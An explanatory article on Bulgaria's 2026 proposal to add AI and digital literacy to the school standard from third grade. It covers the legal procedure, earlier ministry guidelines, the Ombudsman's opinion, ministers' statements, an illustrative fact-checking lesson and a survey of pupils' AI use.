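# Bulgaria's plan to bring AI into school lessons from third grade

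## What should a reader know about Bulgarian schools and their earlier AI policy?

In February 2026 Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science ("the ministry") presented a "Vision for the use of AI in class" together with draft changes to the school curriculum. The draft would bring AI into lessons from third grade, when pupils are about nine, up to twelfth, the last year of school. It amends a 2015 ministerial ordinance, according to the Bulgarian Ombudsman's *The Ombudsman supports the use of artificial intelligence in education* (2026).

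### From the school act to the lesson

Children in Bulgaria start school at six or seven and must stay until sixteen. The twelve grades are divided into four stages. Eurydice's *Single-structure primary and lower secondary education* (2023), part of the EU's description of national school systems, covers the first two stages. GuideBG's *K12 education Bulgaria*, a guide for newcomers, covers the upper two and the exams. PIRLS 2016's *Overview of Education System*, a country profile in an international reading study, gives the ages for primary school, and the later ages are calculated from those.

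| Grades | Stage | Age at start and end | National exam at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Primary | 6–7 to 10–11 | After grade 4 |
| 5–7 | Lower secondary | 10–11 to 13–14 | After grade 7 |
| 8–10 | First upper secondary stage | 13–14 to 16–17 | After grade 10 |
| 11–12 | Second upper secondary stage | 16–17 to 18–19 | School-leaving exams after grade 12 |

A third-grader therefore has two years of school behind them and is still in primary.

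Lesson content depends on a chain of documents. The Pre-school and School Education Act is at the top, and only parliament can change it. Under the Act, Ordinance No. 5 of 30 November 2015 contains the state educational standard for general education, a binding list of what pupils should know and be able to do by the end of each stage. Each syllabus turns that list into an official programme for one subject in one grade, with topics, expected results and new vocabulary. Textbooks follow the syllabus and need the ministry's approval, and teachers plan lessons from both.

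The state examines pupils on the standard. The fourth-grade Bulgarian exam measures each child against the results set out in Ordinance No. 5 and in the syllabuses for grades one to four, according to the ministry's plan for the exam, *Модел на националното външно оценяване по български език и литература* (2024).

A recent order on computing lessons gives some idea of how quickly the curriculum changes. On 16 January 2024 the education minister, Galin Tsokov, signed the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Заповед № РД09-102* (2024), which approved new syllabuses for grades three and four under Article 78 of the act. They were to be phased in, starting with children who entered third grade in the 2024–25 school year. On that schedule, fourth graders started the new syllabus in autumn 2025, about twenty months after the order was signed. Schools were to keep using the old textbooks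 until the ministry approved new ones, so for a while teachers could be teaching the new syllabus from a book written for the old one.

The February 2026 draft would change the standard, which sits one level above the syllabuses. Anything it adds would reach children only through new syllabuses and, in time, new textbooks. According to Eurydice's *National reforms in school education* (2024), the state has provided free textbooks in general education subjects for every grade since 2024–25, so new books are also a public expense.

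### What third- and fourth-graders already learn about computers

Computer modelling is a compulsory computing subject in grades three and four. Krasimir Valchev, education minister at the time, announced it at a conference in 2018, during Bulgaria's presidency of the Council of the EU, as a new third-grade subject for the following school year. According to the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Minister Krasimir Valchev*, the aim was for children to create in a digital environment from a very early age. He also told the conference that digital skills would have to be part of all subjects, an idea repeated in the plans for AI.

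Third-graders spend most of the year on block programming, in which they drag ready-made commands into a sequence to make an on-screen character move, speak or repeat an action. In its *Учебна програма по компютърно моделиране за III клас* (2024), the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science expects pupils to learn the words "algorithm" and "loop", find mistakes in finished code and make a short animated story or greeting card. Pupils first learn to switch a device on and off safely, type short texts in Bulgarian and Latin letters, save files and manage a user profile with a password. They also learn not to give out personal information online. A teacher or parent must supervise the creation of any profile.

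In fourth grade, pupils write more complicated programs using conditions (which make a program do one thing if a statement is true and another if it is false), variables and random numbers. They control programmable devices and build a game that keeps score. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Учебна програма по компютърно моделиране за IV клас* (2024) also introduces copyright and includes one line, closely relevant to chatbots, that pupils should realise not all information in the virtual world is reliable. Projects make up half of the recommended mark. Both syllabuses call for a separate computer workplace for every pupil, and neither mentions AI.

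From fifth grade, the subject continues as computer modelling and information technologies. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Учебна програма по компютърно моделиране и информационни технологии за VII клас* (2023) sets the curriculum for seventh grade, the last year of the compulsory lower secondary course.

One plausible reason the AI plan starts in third grade is that computer modelling does too. Third-graders are the youngest pupils with a compulsory computing lesson and a teacher for it, and the syllabus already covers passwords, typing and personal data. *Artificial intelligence in schools*, a report by the national television broadcaster BNT, says AI will arrive "as early as third grade" and quotes several teachers in favour, but gives no reason for choosing third grade over second or fifth. Computer modelling would also explain only part of the plan, since the teachers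 in the report talk mostly about mathematics and Bulgarian.

### Learning about AI and learning with it

Much of the argument over the plan concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do. Schools are supposed to teach AI literacy, which means knowing roughly how AI works and being able to use it, question its output and judge when not to use it.

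In computer modelling, the child chooses every instruction in a block program, so if a character walks the wrong way, the child can find the block responsible and move it. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's AI guidelines (2024) define AI as software that can generate predictions, recommendations or decisions from incomplete and unclear information, without predefined instructions. A pupil who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot has no faulty block to find and has to check the answer against something else. The fourth-grade line about unreliable information is closer to that skill than any of the programming is.

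"AI in lessons" can mean two things, and the distinction matters for almost everything that follows:

- **Learning about AI** makes AI the thing studied. A class might discuss why a chatbot can give a wrong answer in confident language, and it could do so with a printed example and no device at all.
- **Learning with AI** makes AI a tool in any subject, in the hands of pupils or of the teacher. Petinka Karcheva, a primary teacher, told BNT that she hoped for help with worksheets and visual tasks for fourth-graders who struggle with division. Those children would learn division and might never touch the software.

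The two overlap in some exercises. One suggestion in the 2024 guidelines is for pupils to write an essay, generate a second one on the same topic with an AI tool, and compare the essays for perspective, depth and creativity, so the lesson covers both writing and AI.

Learning about AI needs a place in the standard and the syllabus if every child is to get it, whereas learning with AI can begin as soon as one teacher uses a chatbot to prepare a worksheet. The pressing questions are then which tool is used, whose data it handles and who supervises its use. A nine-year-old using a chatbot is also a different case from a teacher using one to prepare a lesson. Bulgarian policy before 2026 was mainly about learning with AI, and it took the form of advice.

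### AI policy before 2026

The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's first long text on AI in education and science dates from 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT reached the public. *Изкуствения интелект в образованието и науката* is an ideas paper, marked as a draft and described in its introduction as a "living document" open to regular revision. Scholars from the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, Sofia University and the Technical University of Sofia helped write it, and the ministry meant it to be a pillar of a national AI strategy. Its examples of AI are chess and Go programs, voice assistants and self-driving cars.

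That paper's case for teaching AI is largely about jobs. It cites a McKinsey estimate that 375 million people worldwide, 14 percent of the workforce, would have to change occupation or learn new skills by 2030, and it presents education and retraining as the only way to cope. One sentence adds a safety argument, that building safe and stable AI systems requires a deep understanding of AI that begins at school. Teaching schoolchildren about AI was therefore already an aim in a ministry document about six years before the Vision, but that document didn't specify a grade.

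ChatGPT shifted the discussion of AI in schools from future jobs to current homework. *AI Implementation Framework for Schools to Be Developed*, a story from the national news agency BTA, reported that Galin Tsokov promised a framework within weeks to set limits on AI use in schools. He set up a working group of more than 40 experts, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Working group at Ministry of Education and Culture to support digitization*. The group included representatives of teachers, school heads, non-governmental organisations and large technology companies, according to Az-buki, the newspaper of the ministry's publishing house.

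The resulting guidelines appeared in early 2024. The ministry's text is headed "draft as of January 2024", while Better Internet for Kids' *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Education System* (2025), an EU summary, dates them to May. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the EU summary, much of the decision about using AI would rest with school principals.

The core of the document is seven principles. AI should help all pupils reach their educational goals and narrow the gaps between them. Its use must comply with the law, and schools should keep personal information out of AI tools unless a tool clearly guarantees its protection. Teachers and pupils should build their skills, and schools should balance opportunities and risks when they introduce AI. Pupils should learn to cite AI openly and be held responsible if they do not. People should make all final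 decisions, including on grades, and the education system should keep reviewing what AI does in schools.

The document warns briefly that overuse may weaken human judgement. It therefore advises teachers to explain when, how and whether to use a tool, and everyone to check the output. The only use it calls "strictly forbidden" is manipulating media with AI for abuse, harassment or threats. The document is not binding, so a school would have to rely on other rules to punish a pupil who broke this ban.

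The text gives mixed guidance on grading. Its sixth principle leaves assessment to the teacher, and the ministry's press office stressed in Az-buki that teachers should never trust AI too much when grading. But the chapter on school administration lists grading among the routine tasks that AI can automate.

The larger gap for a plan that starts with nine-year-olds is that the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science set no minimum age in the guidelines and gave no separate advice for primary pupils. In its worked example for pupils, the ministry suggests that they use ChatGPT as a personal revision assistant, at home or during supervised study hours at school, but warns that they must learn not to trust it blindly.

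The worked examples for teachers show more of the tool's faults. ChatGPT exceeds the time limit for a lesson plan, sets a word problem that requires dividing 25 by 3, and writes clumsy Bulgarian. The advice that follows is less sound. Teachers read that the more often they correct ChatGPT, the more correctly it will write each next time. Corrections affect the current conversation but do not immediately retrain the model, so a teacher who repeated this claim in class would be teaching a mistake about how AI works.

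In draft guidelines from January 2024, the education ministry urged schools to discuss AI "in various subjects and grades". That same month, under the same minister, it approved two binding syllabuses in its order on computer modelling, and neither mentioned AI. The guidelines did contain an early step towards the later plan, a suggestion that principals talk with teachers about putting AI into the curriculum. Deputy minister Nataliya Miteva presented the guidelines to school heads and reminded them that a working group was already preparing a vision for a new curriculum, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Deputy Minister Miteva*.

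*Изкуствен интелект в българското училищно образование*, a World Bank report by Spasova, Muñoz-Nájar and colleagues (2025), lists the main documents behind Bulgaria's policy, including a national AI concept to 2030, an education framework to 2030 and an action plan for AI in education for 2025–2029. It found a gap between the ambitions in these documents and what schools were ready to do, with weak coordination between institutions and no long-term funding, and recommended a national roadmap.

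A bill from opposition politicians in Democratic Bulgaria would have made digital competence a specific goal of general education. This included the ability to use AI applications, according to BTA's *Democratic Bulgaria Tables Amendments to Education Act to Prioritize AI*. The bill was discussed at a round table in parliament in July 2025, according to BTA's *Experts and Legislators Debate Pre-school and School Education Act Amendments* (2025).

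BTA's *MPs to Debate Pre-school and School Education Act Revisions on First Reading* describes two bills from the alliance Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria that were on the agenda in October. Elisaveta Belobradova and other MPs asked the state to adopt a strategy for digitisation and the use of AI in education, to secure equal access to good schooling. Nikolay Denkov's group wanted the act to include a principle of ethical, safe and educational use of AI. In BTA's summary, neither proposal specifies a grade or a subject. Third-grade teachers would therefore still have needed a syllabus, although the strategy would have obliged the government to plan and the principle would have given parents and schools something to appeal to.

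The cabinet's own bill, on the same agenda, covered language support, the status of mathematics schools and a new subject on virtues and religions. BTA's summary of the bill does not mention AI. Parliament passed the bill on first reading by 169 votes to 3, with 28 abstentions, according to BTA's *Parliament Passes First-reading Revisions Introducing Virtues and Religion School Subject* (2025). Four months later the ministry took up AI through Ordinance No. 5, which a minister can amend without a parliamentary vote.

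## What exactly did the ministry propose?

The February 2026 proposal consists of two documents. The Vision is a non-binding description of how the ministry would like teachers and pupils to use AI. The draft amendment to Ordinance No. 5 would add AI to the state educational standard, so schools would have to teach it.

The following account is based on press reports and on the summary that Ombudsman Velislava Delcheva's office published of her opinion on the draft, not on the text of the Vision or the amendment.

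### The Vision and the teacher's new role

The Vision describes the teacher as an "intellectual mentor" and navigator. Delcheva similarly wrote in her opinion of a teacher who remains a source of knowledge but also guides pupils through the digital environment, according to the Bulgarian Ombudsman. The Bulgarian Association of Software Companies (BASSCOM) survey of schools' readiness for AI also gives teachers the leading role in introducing it, according to BNR's *95% of Bulgarian students use AI for learning purposes* (2026).

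A pupil might bring a chatbot's answer to class, and the teacher would help the pupil judge it. This is arguably harder than giving a prepared lesson, because the teacher cannot know in advance what the answer will contain. A mentor needs to know the subject at least as well as a traditional teacher does, and needs some idea of the mistakes chatbots make.

The public statements contain a general principle but few rules on what pupils may do with AI. Delcheva wants AI to guide pupils to knowledge, not substitute for it. She thinks it could be used in pupils' research and creative work, and in feedback between teachers and pupils. Education minister Georgi Valchev took a similar line in October 2026, when he presented a platform of ready-made lessons based on two Intel programmes. Duma's *МОН представи нова електронна платформа за учене* (2026) reports his view that AI should stimulate pupils'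 development rather than give them ready answers.

Atanas Chalakov, a twelfth-grader, told BNT that pupils should take the information AI provides, make a plan from it, and combine it with their own knowledge. One teacher could call that guided research, while another could object that the AI supplied the content before the pupil had tried to remember any. Delcheva's distinction between a guide and a substitute doesn't settle which teacher is right, and a nine-year-old would need a much simpler rule.

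In BTA's *AI Should Help School Students and Support Teachers, Education Minister Says*, the minister argues that education must stay conservative in its core mission while being progressive in its teaching methods. On that view, AI is mainly a new way to teach the existing content. The draft amendment goes further because it would add to that content.

### What the draft would add to the standard

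The draft covers AI and digital literacy together for grades three to twelve. The standard sets results for each stage, so pupils would have to reach any new ones by the end of grades four, seven, ten and twelve. "From third grade" therefore probably means that the syllabuses would divide the work between third and fourth grade, and pupils would have to reach the first AI results by the end of fourth grade.

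Neither Delcheva's summary nor BTA's *Ombudsman Backs Proposed Integration of AI in School Curricula* specifies what the ministry expects students to learn at each stage or which subjects would cover it. Both accounts describe AI as becoming part of the existing curriculum, and neither mentions a separate AI subject or extra hours.

Delcheva stressed that pupils need to think critically, check facts, recognise false information and algorithmic bias, and use AI ethically and responsibly. (Algorithmic bias is a pattern of errors in a computer system that puts some groups at a disadvantage.) It is unclear from her summary which of these skills are in the draft and which she would like to see there.

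The table sorts the skills and uses that Delcheva named into learning about AI and learning with AI. This division is an interpretation and does not come from the ministry.

| Skill or use | Kind of learning | What the class would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising algorithmic bias | About AI | An example to discuss |
| Checking facts and recognising false information | About AI, if the text comes from an AI tool | A text and a reliable source |
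| Ethical responsibility in using AI | Both | Cases to discuss, and perhaps a tool |
| Research and creative work | With AI | An AI tool for pupils |
| Feedback between teachers and pupils | With AI | Possibly a tool for the teacher only |

The draft's cost and risk depend heavily on the verb in each expected result. If fourth-graders must *explain* that an AI tool can be wrong, a school can meet the standard with a printed page. If they must *use* an AI tool to find information, every primary school in the country needs a tool that nine- and ten-year-olds may lawfully use, and an adult to supervise them. A news report could describe both versions in almost the same way.

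The teachers BNT interviewed mostly hoped that pupils would learn with AI. They expected it to help children with special educational needs and children with advanced abilities. In Bulgarian lessons, it could produce pictures to go with literary works and generate grammar exercises. Yulia Kyurkchieva, who teaches mathematics, wanted to use it to generate tasks of one type at several difficulty levels and check the answers quickly, so that she could see gaps in pupils' knowledge in time.

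None of this requires amending Ordinance No. 5. The amendment would matter more for lessons that teach children what AI is and how to question it, which these teachers barely discussed.

### One skill, from the standard to a fourth-grade lesson

Fact-checking is a good skill to trace through the system, because Delcheva named it and young children can practise it. The wording of the result and the lesson below are illustrations, not quotations from the draft.

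Suppose the amended standard contained this result for the end of grade four: "Checks a statement produced by an AI tool against another source." The minister would then have to put it into a syllabus, but could do so with a small addition that left the rest of the syllabus unchanged. A draft order by the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science (2023), for example, amends the third-grade syllabuses of 2017 piece by piece, and its first change adds one sentence to the end of the introduction to the Bulgarian language syllabus.

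The new learning outcome could be added to computer modelling. The fourth-grade syllabus, which the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science (2024) approved in January of that year, already expects pupils to realise that not all information in the virtual world is reliable. The new outcome would have them act on that knowledge. The syllabus would probably also need a new term, such as "chatbot", and a topic under which to teach it.

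**An illustrative lesson.** The teacher hands out a short printed text and tells the class that it came from a chatbot:

> Musala is the highest peak in Bulgaria. It is 2,925 metres high and is in the Pirin mountains. On a sunny day in August, more than 800 people climb it.

The children work in pairs with a map of Bulgaria. They underline each claim and mark it as true, false or impossible to check. The map confirms the height and shows no higher peak, but it also shows that Musala is in the Rila mountains, not in Pirin. The number of climbers isn't on the map, so the children should mark that claim "impossible to check", even though the number sounds plausible. The class then discusses whether the false sentence sounded less certain than the true one, and where they might look for the number of climbers.

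The teacher may well have to plant the mistake. A current chatbot will usually put Musala in the right mountains, and a class that waits for it to fail could conclude that checking is a waste of time. A teacher who plants the error should tell the children at the end, or they may come away thinking that chatbots routinely get simple geography wrong. Children should learn to check a text that is mostly right, which takes more patience than spotting an absurd one.

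The lesson also depends on ordinary reading skills. Ganka Topalova, who teaches Bulgarian language and literature, told BNT that pupils in lower and upper secondary school increasingly struggle to extract and interpret information, and often don't understand words that adults consider basic. A child has to separate the four claims in the Musala text before checking them. These difficulties are a reason to teach at least part of the AI material in Bulgarian lessons, where pupils already practise close reading, and to doubt that a few lessons on AI would be enough to produce critical thinkers.

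If the children asked a chatbot the questions themselves, the lesson would be livelier and each pair would get a different text to check. But it would also raise issues with accounts, personal data and age limits, and a class of beginners would learn little more about fact-checking.

### Can schools assess the new skills?

Delcheva supported the draft but listed the lack of clear ways to assess the new competencies among its risks. The standard is supposed to describe results, so if teachers can't tell whether pupils have reached them, the ministry won't know whether the reform has worked.

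The Musala exercise suggests that the problem is manageable for some skills. A teacher could test these by giving each child a new text with one false claim and one that the available source can't settle. The child would mark both and point to the evidence. Two teachers would probably give the same answer the same grade, and the test would need no computer.

Ethical responsibility is much harder to assess. A ten-year-old can write that it is wrong to hand in a chatbot's work as their own and then do so at home. A written test would measure whether the child knows the rule, but the standard would presumably be about behaviour. Critical thinking is difficult to assess for a different reason. A pupil may be good at questioning a text about mountains but poor at questioning one about history, where they know less. A single mark for "critical thinking about AI" would hide this difference.

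AI could also make existing assessment less reliable. Computer modelling projects make up half of the recommended mark in fourth grade. If pupils are allowed to use AI to produce the pictures, text or code in these projects, the teacher needs to know which parts the child made. The teacher could watch each child change something in the finished program, for example making the game subtract a point for a wrong move. That would test understanding fairly well, but it takes time to do with every pupil.

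The choice of subject also affects how fact-checking can be assessed. Fourth-graders sit a national exam in Bulgarian but not in computer modelling. If the ministry put fact-checking into the standard for Bulgarian, the exam could include a task in which pupils compare two short texts, though teachers might then drill that task and neglect the wider habit of checking facts. If it put the skill only into computer modelling, the evidence would come from teachers' own marks, which are harder to compare between schools.

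BNT also reports that AI could help teachers assess pupils "quickly and objectively". This would not answer Delcheva's objection. A program can check a hundred division exercises because the right answers are known, but someone has to decide what counts as a good answer about bias or responsibility before a program can mark it. Marking pupils' work quickly does not make the marking objective, and the EU's AI Act treats the grading of pupils by AI as a high-risk use, which requires strict controls.

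Neither Delcheva's summary nor BTA's account of her opinion includes a reply from the ministry on assessment. The new syllabuses would be the obvious place for one, since they could set out sample tasks and how much each should count toward the mark.

### A full curriculum, and few limits on use

The other main objection is that the draft adds to a full curriculum without limiting how schools use AI. Delcheva's published summary warns of excessive reliance on technology and calls for additional rules, but it does not mention overloaded timetables. The concern about overload arises because each new learning outcome needs lesson time, which has to be taken from other material.

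The ministry could add hours, remove older material or fit AI into existing lessons. Adding hours would involve a different ordinance, No. 4, which governs the study plan and so the time given to each subject. The ministry put changes to Ordinance No. 4 out for consultation in February 2026, but the reasons given in *Проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 4* (Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science, 2026) begin with a different problem, the individual study plans of pupils with special educational needs.

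The ministry seems most likely to fit AI into existing lessons, since both accounts of the draft describe integration. Overload is also hardest to see with this option, because the timetable looks the same as before. The Musala lesson would add little to the workload if it replaced a lesson spent revising the mountains of Bulgaria, but twenty such additions across five subjects would be much harder to fit in. Whether the draft overloads the curriculum depends on how many results it adds and what the ministry removes in return, and the accounts give neither.

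The draft on Ordinance No. 4 shows one reason to spread AI over several subjects. Under the rules in force when the ministry wrote it, an individual plan for a pupil with special educational needs could leave out whole subjects. It could also cut the time for the remaining ones by up to 50 percent in basic education, which ends with grade seven, and by up to 70 percent in secondary education. If AI literacy were taught only in computer modelling, pupils whose plans left out that subject would not be taught AI literacy at all. The teachers interviewed by BNT expected pupils with special educational needs to be among those AI would help most.

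A standard is an awkward place to put limits on AI use. Ordinance No. 5 describes what pupils should learn, whereas a rule that third-graders may use a chatbot only with a teacher present is about how schools behave. The ministry could therefore reply that the limits belong elsewhere. The AI guidelines of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science (2024) already have a chapter on risks and forbidden use, but Better Internet for Kids notes that they are only advice. If the amendment passed with nothing else, schools would have to teach AI without equally binding rules on how to use it.

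Delcheva recommended that the ministry consider a list of certified, safe AI tools for schools, along with further rules on child protection, transparency and human oversight. With a list, teachers would not have to judge each product's safety and privacy terms themselves. Somebody would have to keep it up to date, since a company can change the model behind a chatbot without renaming the chatbot. The list would also govern only the choice of tool, so a pupil could still use an approved chatbot to avoid writing an essay.

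Some teachers who welcome AI also want limits. Petinka Karcheva, the primary teacher who hoped for help with worksheets, told BNT that schools must "clearly define the boundaries that children should not cross". For primary classes, these boundaries could be a short list covering which tools are allowed, whether an adult has to be present, what children must never type in, and which tasks they do without AI. The last would best address Delcheva's concern about reliance on technology. A fourth-grader still learning to write a paragraph or divide by a two-digit number needs practice that a chatbot could easily take away. If schools are told only to use AI responsibly, each will have to decide for itself when that practice comes first.

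## Has the plan become law, and has it reached classrooms?

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the plan had become law. No ministry release or news report found up to then records a minister signing the AI amendment to Ordinance No. 5, and no published version has been found in the State Gazette, the official journal for Bulgarian laws and ordinances. The latest confirmed record of the amendment is from 24 April, when it was still a draft and Ombudsman Velislava Delcheva commented on it. It may have been adopted since, because a technical amendment can appear in the Gazette without press coverage. But the education minister's statements that summer and autumn suggest that no new standard was in force, and nothing indicates that third-graders began the school year with a different curriculum.

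### How a draft becomes an ordinance

A minister can change Ordinance No. 5 without a vote in parliament, but the ministry must first publish the draft with written reasons and invite public comments. It then publishes its replies, the minister signs the final text, and the State Gazette prints it.

Almost every step of the 2023 amendment is documented. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's statement of reasons, *Мотиви към проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба 5* (2023), is dated 21 July. It describes nearly two years of reviewing the existing syllabuses with teachers, psychologists and specialists in teaching methods, so the short public stage followed a long preparation. Three days later, a history and geography teacher in Varna emailed her comments. They come first in the ministry's table of replies (2023), dated 25 August, which records whether the ministry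 accepted each proposal and, if not, why.

The final text, the ministry's *Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 5 от 2015 г* (2023), appeared in the Gazette on 1 September and took effect the same day. It amends the standard row by row. Its first paragraph, for instance, changes entries in the table of what pupils should be able to do in Bulgarian by the end of lower secondary school. An AI amendment in this form would have to name the subjects and stages it changes, information missing from the public accounts of the draft.

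An earlier amendment followed much the same timetable. The ministry's *Проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 5* (2018) was open for comment from 15 August to 14 September 2018, and the Gazette published an amendment to the ordinance two weeks later.

| Step | 2018 amendment | 2023 amendment | AI amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and reasons open for comment | 15 August | 21 July | No date found |
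| Replies to comments | No date found | 25 August | None found |
| Publication in the State Gazette | 28 September | 1 September | None found |

No opening or closing date for the consultation on the AI draft has been found. The 2018 amendment took 44 days from the first step to the last, and the 2023 one took 42. At that pace, the AI amendment would have appeared in the Gazette in early June even if the ministry had opened the draft for comment as late as 24 April, when Delcheva's office published its summary.

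The reasons published in 2023 list the earlier amendments to the ordinance, from September 2018, 2019 and 2020, and the 2023 amendment also came out in September. The ministry therefore seems to aim for the start of the school year. Missing June would not have meant much by itself, but the absence of any trace of the AI amendment in September 2026 is more significant.

The draft on Ordinance No. 4 went through the same public consultation from 10 February to 12 March 2026. The ministry's consultation page has the draft, the reasons for it and a long, angry objection submitted the night before the deadline, but the section for the ministry's replies is blank.

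Readers can check this in an up-to-date legal database, where the heading of Ordinance No. 5 lists every amendment by Gazette issue and date. A 2026 entry would show that the minister had amended the standard, and the text of that issue would show whether the change involved AI.

### Three ministers

Fakti.bg's *MES proposes exams with more practical tasks* (2025) reports that education minister Krasimir Valchev proposed more practical tasks and more time for skills in upper secondary school at a press conference that July. He presented these as quick measures alongside the complete curriculum revision the ministry had already begun. He was still minister in December, when Az-buki (2025) quoted him arguing that schools with a record of successful innovation should be free to try new things without prior approval. A school with that freedom could presumably have experimented with AI lessons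 long before a national standard required them.

It is unclear who presented the Vision in February 2026, because the accounts of the plan credit the ministry and name no minister. The Vision could date from Krasimir Valchev's last weeks in office or from the caretaker government that followed. The president appoints a caretaker government to serve until an election produces a new one, and that election took place on 19 April 2026, according to the news site Cross.bg (2026).

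Delcheva addressed her opinion to Sergey Ignatov, the caretaker education minister. Her office published its summary on 24 April, five days after the election.

Delcheva mostly supported the draft ordinance, which an ombudsman's opinion can't block. She called the changes "timely and necessary" and thought the draft largely in line with UNESCO's guidance on generative AI and the EU's AI Act, according to the Bulgarian Ombudsman. Her reservations were about the conditions in which schools would carry it out. She warned that the reform could widen the gap between schools and between regions, and that teachers would need good training and schools adequate equipment. She also asked for a broader approach to mental health in schools, including programmes in social and emotional skills, to help children adapt to a fast-changing digital environment.

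None of these objections required the ministry to rewrite the draft. A minister could have cited her endorsement to justify signing it and promised to deal with training and equipment separately. The same opinion could also have justified waiting, because a ministry could meet few of her conditions within a few weeks.

Ignatov is not known to have commented on the AI draft, signed it or withdrawn it. Ordinances don't go through parliament, so the election did not in itself stop the draft. Still, a caretaker has an obvious reason to leave a change covering ten grades to a successor.

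Georgi Valchev was in office by 30 June 2026, when he presented the BASSCOM survey. According to Iliana Penova's *Задачата на образователната система е да създаде ясни правила* (2026), published by the Focus news agency, he said the education system still had to create clear rules and provide support, and that bringing AI into schools needed broad public consensus. He argued that every new technology frightens people and that a frightened system gets poor results, so the ministry should work out its approach through research and discussion.

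This is a reasonable argument for consulting people but a poor test of when to act. An ordinance needs a signature and a finished consultation, but nobody can say when a consensus is broad enough. According to BNR, he also said on the same occasion that schools were moving at different speeds and differed in their capacity to use AI well. That could justify waiting for the slower schools, but it could equally justify a common standard, since without one the children in those schools may learn nothing about AI.

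He went further in a television interview that summer. BTA's *Minister Valchev* reports him saying that regulations on the use of AI in schools were being prepared, and that new curricula and textbooks would not be ready until at least 2028, though he would try to shorten the wait by a year. He explained that the whole system had to be overhauled and the textbooks piloted and tested. He was speaking about the curriculum in general and had just discussed the tenth-grade mathematics exam, in which the average mark was slightly above 3 out of 6. In his view, pupils rush through the material, lose motivation and fall badly behind in the later grades. This view gives him reason to be wary of adding anything to the standard before taking something out.

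Georgi Valchev still aims to bring AI into schools, but his public emphasis has moved from what pupils must learn to how teachers and schools should use the technology. Neither BTA's account of the interview nor BNR's account of the June event mentions the amendment to Ordinance No. 5. He doesn't appear to have rejected the amendment, but if he has made it part of the general overhaul, it will be delayed by one or two years.

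### What happened when the school year began

The plan was originally meant to move much faster. In its report on AI in schools, BNT said that the changes were expected "as early as the next academic year" and that teachers would receive training. The plan was presented in February 2026, so that meant the 2026–27 school year.

Even without delays, the timetable was barely possible. If the consultation had opened at the end of February, a six-week procedure would have produced the amended standard in mid-April. New syllabuses come after the standard. In the last round, the minister signed the order on computer modelling in January 2024, four and a half months after the Gazette published the 2023 amendment. The two acts may not have been directly linked, but with the same interval in 2026, teachers would have received new syllabuses at the end of August, with no time left for training or textbooks.

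Georgi Valchev spoke in Varna on 24 September, shortly after the school year began. Maria Atanasova's *Трябва да се намери баланс между традиционните методи и новите технологии в преподаването* (2026), published by Fakti.bg, gives the fullest account of his remarks. He promised that the ministry would "very soon" propose models that would let any teacher bring AI and other electronic resources into lessons without too much effort, but called this a difficult and slow process. He argued that schools needed a balance between traditional methods and new technology, and pointed out that Finland, Sweden and Norway were rethinking their early reliance on electronic resources.

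His promise that the ministry would propose models for using AI in lessons is the best evidence about the first weeks of term. It suggests that teachers did not have those models when the year began.

The newspaper Standart ran the story that day under a headline announcing "new rules in school", but in Atanasova's account he promised models. A teacher could ignore a model, which might show how to produce division worksheets at three levels of difficulty, but a school would have to obey a rule, which might forbid third-graders to use a chatbot without an adult present. The minister had said in the summer that regulations were on the way, but no published rules have turned up for the months that followed. Schools have only the non-binding guidelines of 2024.

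A headline from 5 October is even easier to misread as the February plan coming into force. Grigor Atanasov (2026), in *Изкуственият интелект влиза в часовете от 3. до 12. клас*, announced that AI "enters lessons from third to twelfth grade". The article was about the ministry's new platform of free lesson materials for teachers, which Mediapool's *Нова платформа ще дава на учителите уроци за STEM и изкуствен интелект* (2026) also covered that day. The materials may well bring AI into some classrooms, but offering them to teachers does not change what pupils have to learn.

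It therefore appears that children who entered third grade in September 2026 were studying computer modelling under the 2024 syllabus, which does not mention AI. Some teachers could choose to add a lesson on chatbots or use a chatbot to prepare worksheets, while others might do neither.

### What would still have to follow

Before pupils see any change in their lessons, Georgi Valchev must still sign the amendment and approve new or amended syllabuses, subject by subject and grade by grade, and teachers must have matching materials.

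In the last round of changes, third-graders began lessons under the new computer modelling syllabus about a year after the amended standard of September 2023, and fourth-graders followed a year later. At roughly that pace, an amendment published in early 2027 would miss the school year that starts in September 2027 and reach third-graders in September 2028. The minister also gave 2028 as the earliest year for the new curricula.

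The wait would matter most to children already in primary school. This year's third-graders will be in fifth grade by autumn 2028, so they would leave the primary stage without covering any of the AI learning outcomes set for the end of fourth grade. If the minister brings the start forward by a year, they would get one of the two years of new material.

The ministry could move faster by separating AI from the overhaul. It could add a few lines to existing syllabuses and give teachers printed examples, without a new textbook. This would suit modest aims such as checking a chatbot's claims against a map. One advantage of waiting is that the ministry could use the overhaul to remove old material and make room for the new. A quick addition would reach today's nine-year-olds, but it would add to a crowded timetable that the minister says pupils are already rushing through.

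The ministry doesn't have to wait for either route to issue rules on the use of AI. The rules need no syllabus or textbook, so it could issue them while it is still deciding what fourth-graders should know.

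## How do Bulgarian pupils and teachers already use AI?

Many pupils already use AI without waiting for rules. In the BASSCOM survey of schools' readiness for AI, 94.7 percent of pupils said they used it for learning at least sometimes, including 47.6 percent who used it every day or several times a week. Most of these pupils were teenagers, though, and the survey contains very little about the nine-year-olds the ministry's plan would start with.

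### Who answered the BASSCOM survey

The ministry commissioned the survey from BASSCOM, and the project ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Lachezar Afrikanov and Margarita Lenkova (2026) wrote the final report, *Изследване на организационната, технологичната и педагогическата готовност*. Participants filled in questionnaires between December 2025 and February 2026, mostly by rating statements from 1 to 5. The researchers also held 12 focus groups, six with pupils and six that combined teachers and school managers.

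| Group | People | Schools | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 10,038 | 62 | About three quarters were 14 or older |
| Teachers | 1,767 | 58 | 43 percent had at least 21 years' experience |
| Managers and administrative staff | 210 | 54 | 40 principals, 106 deputy principals and 64 others |

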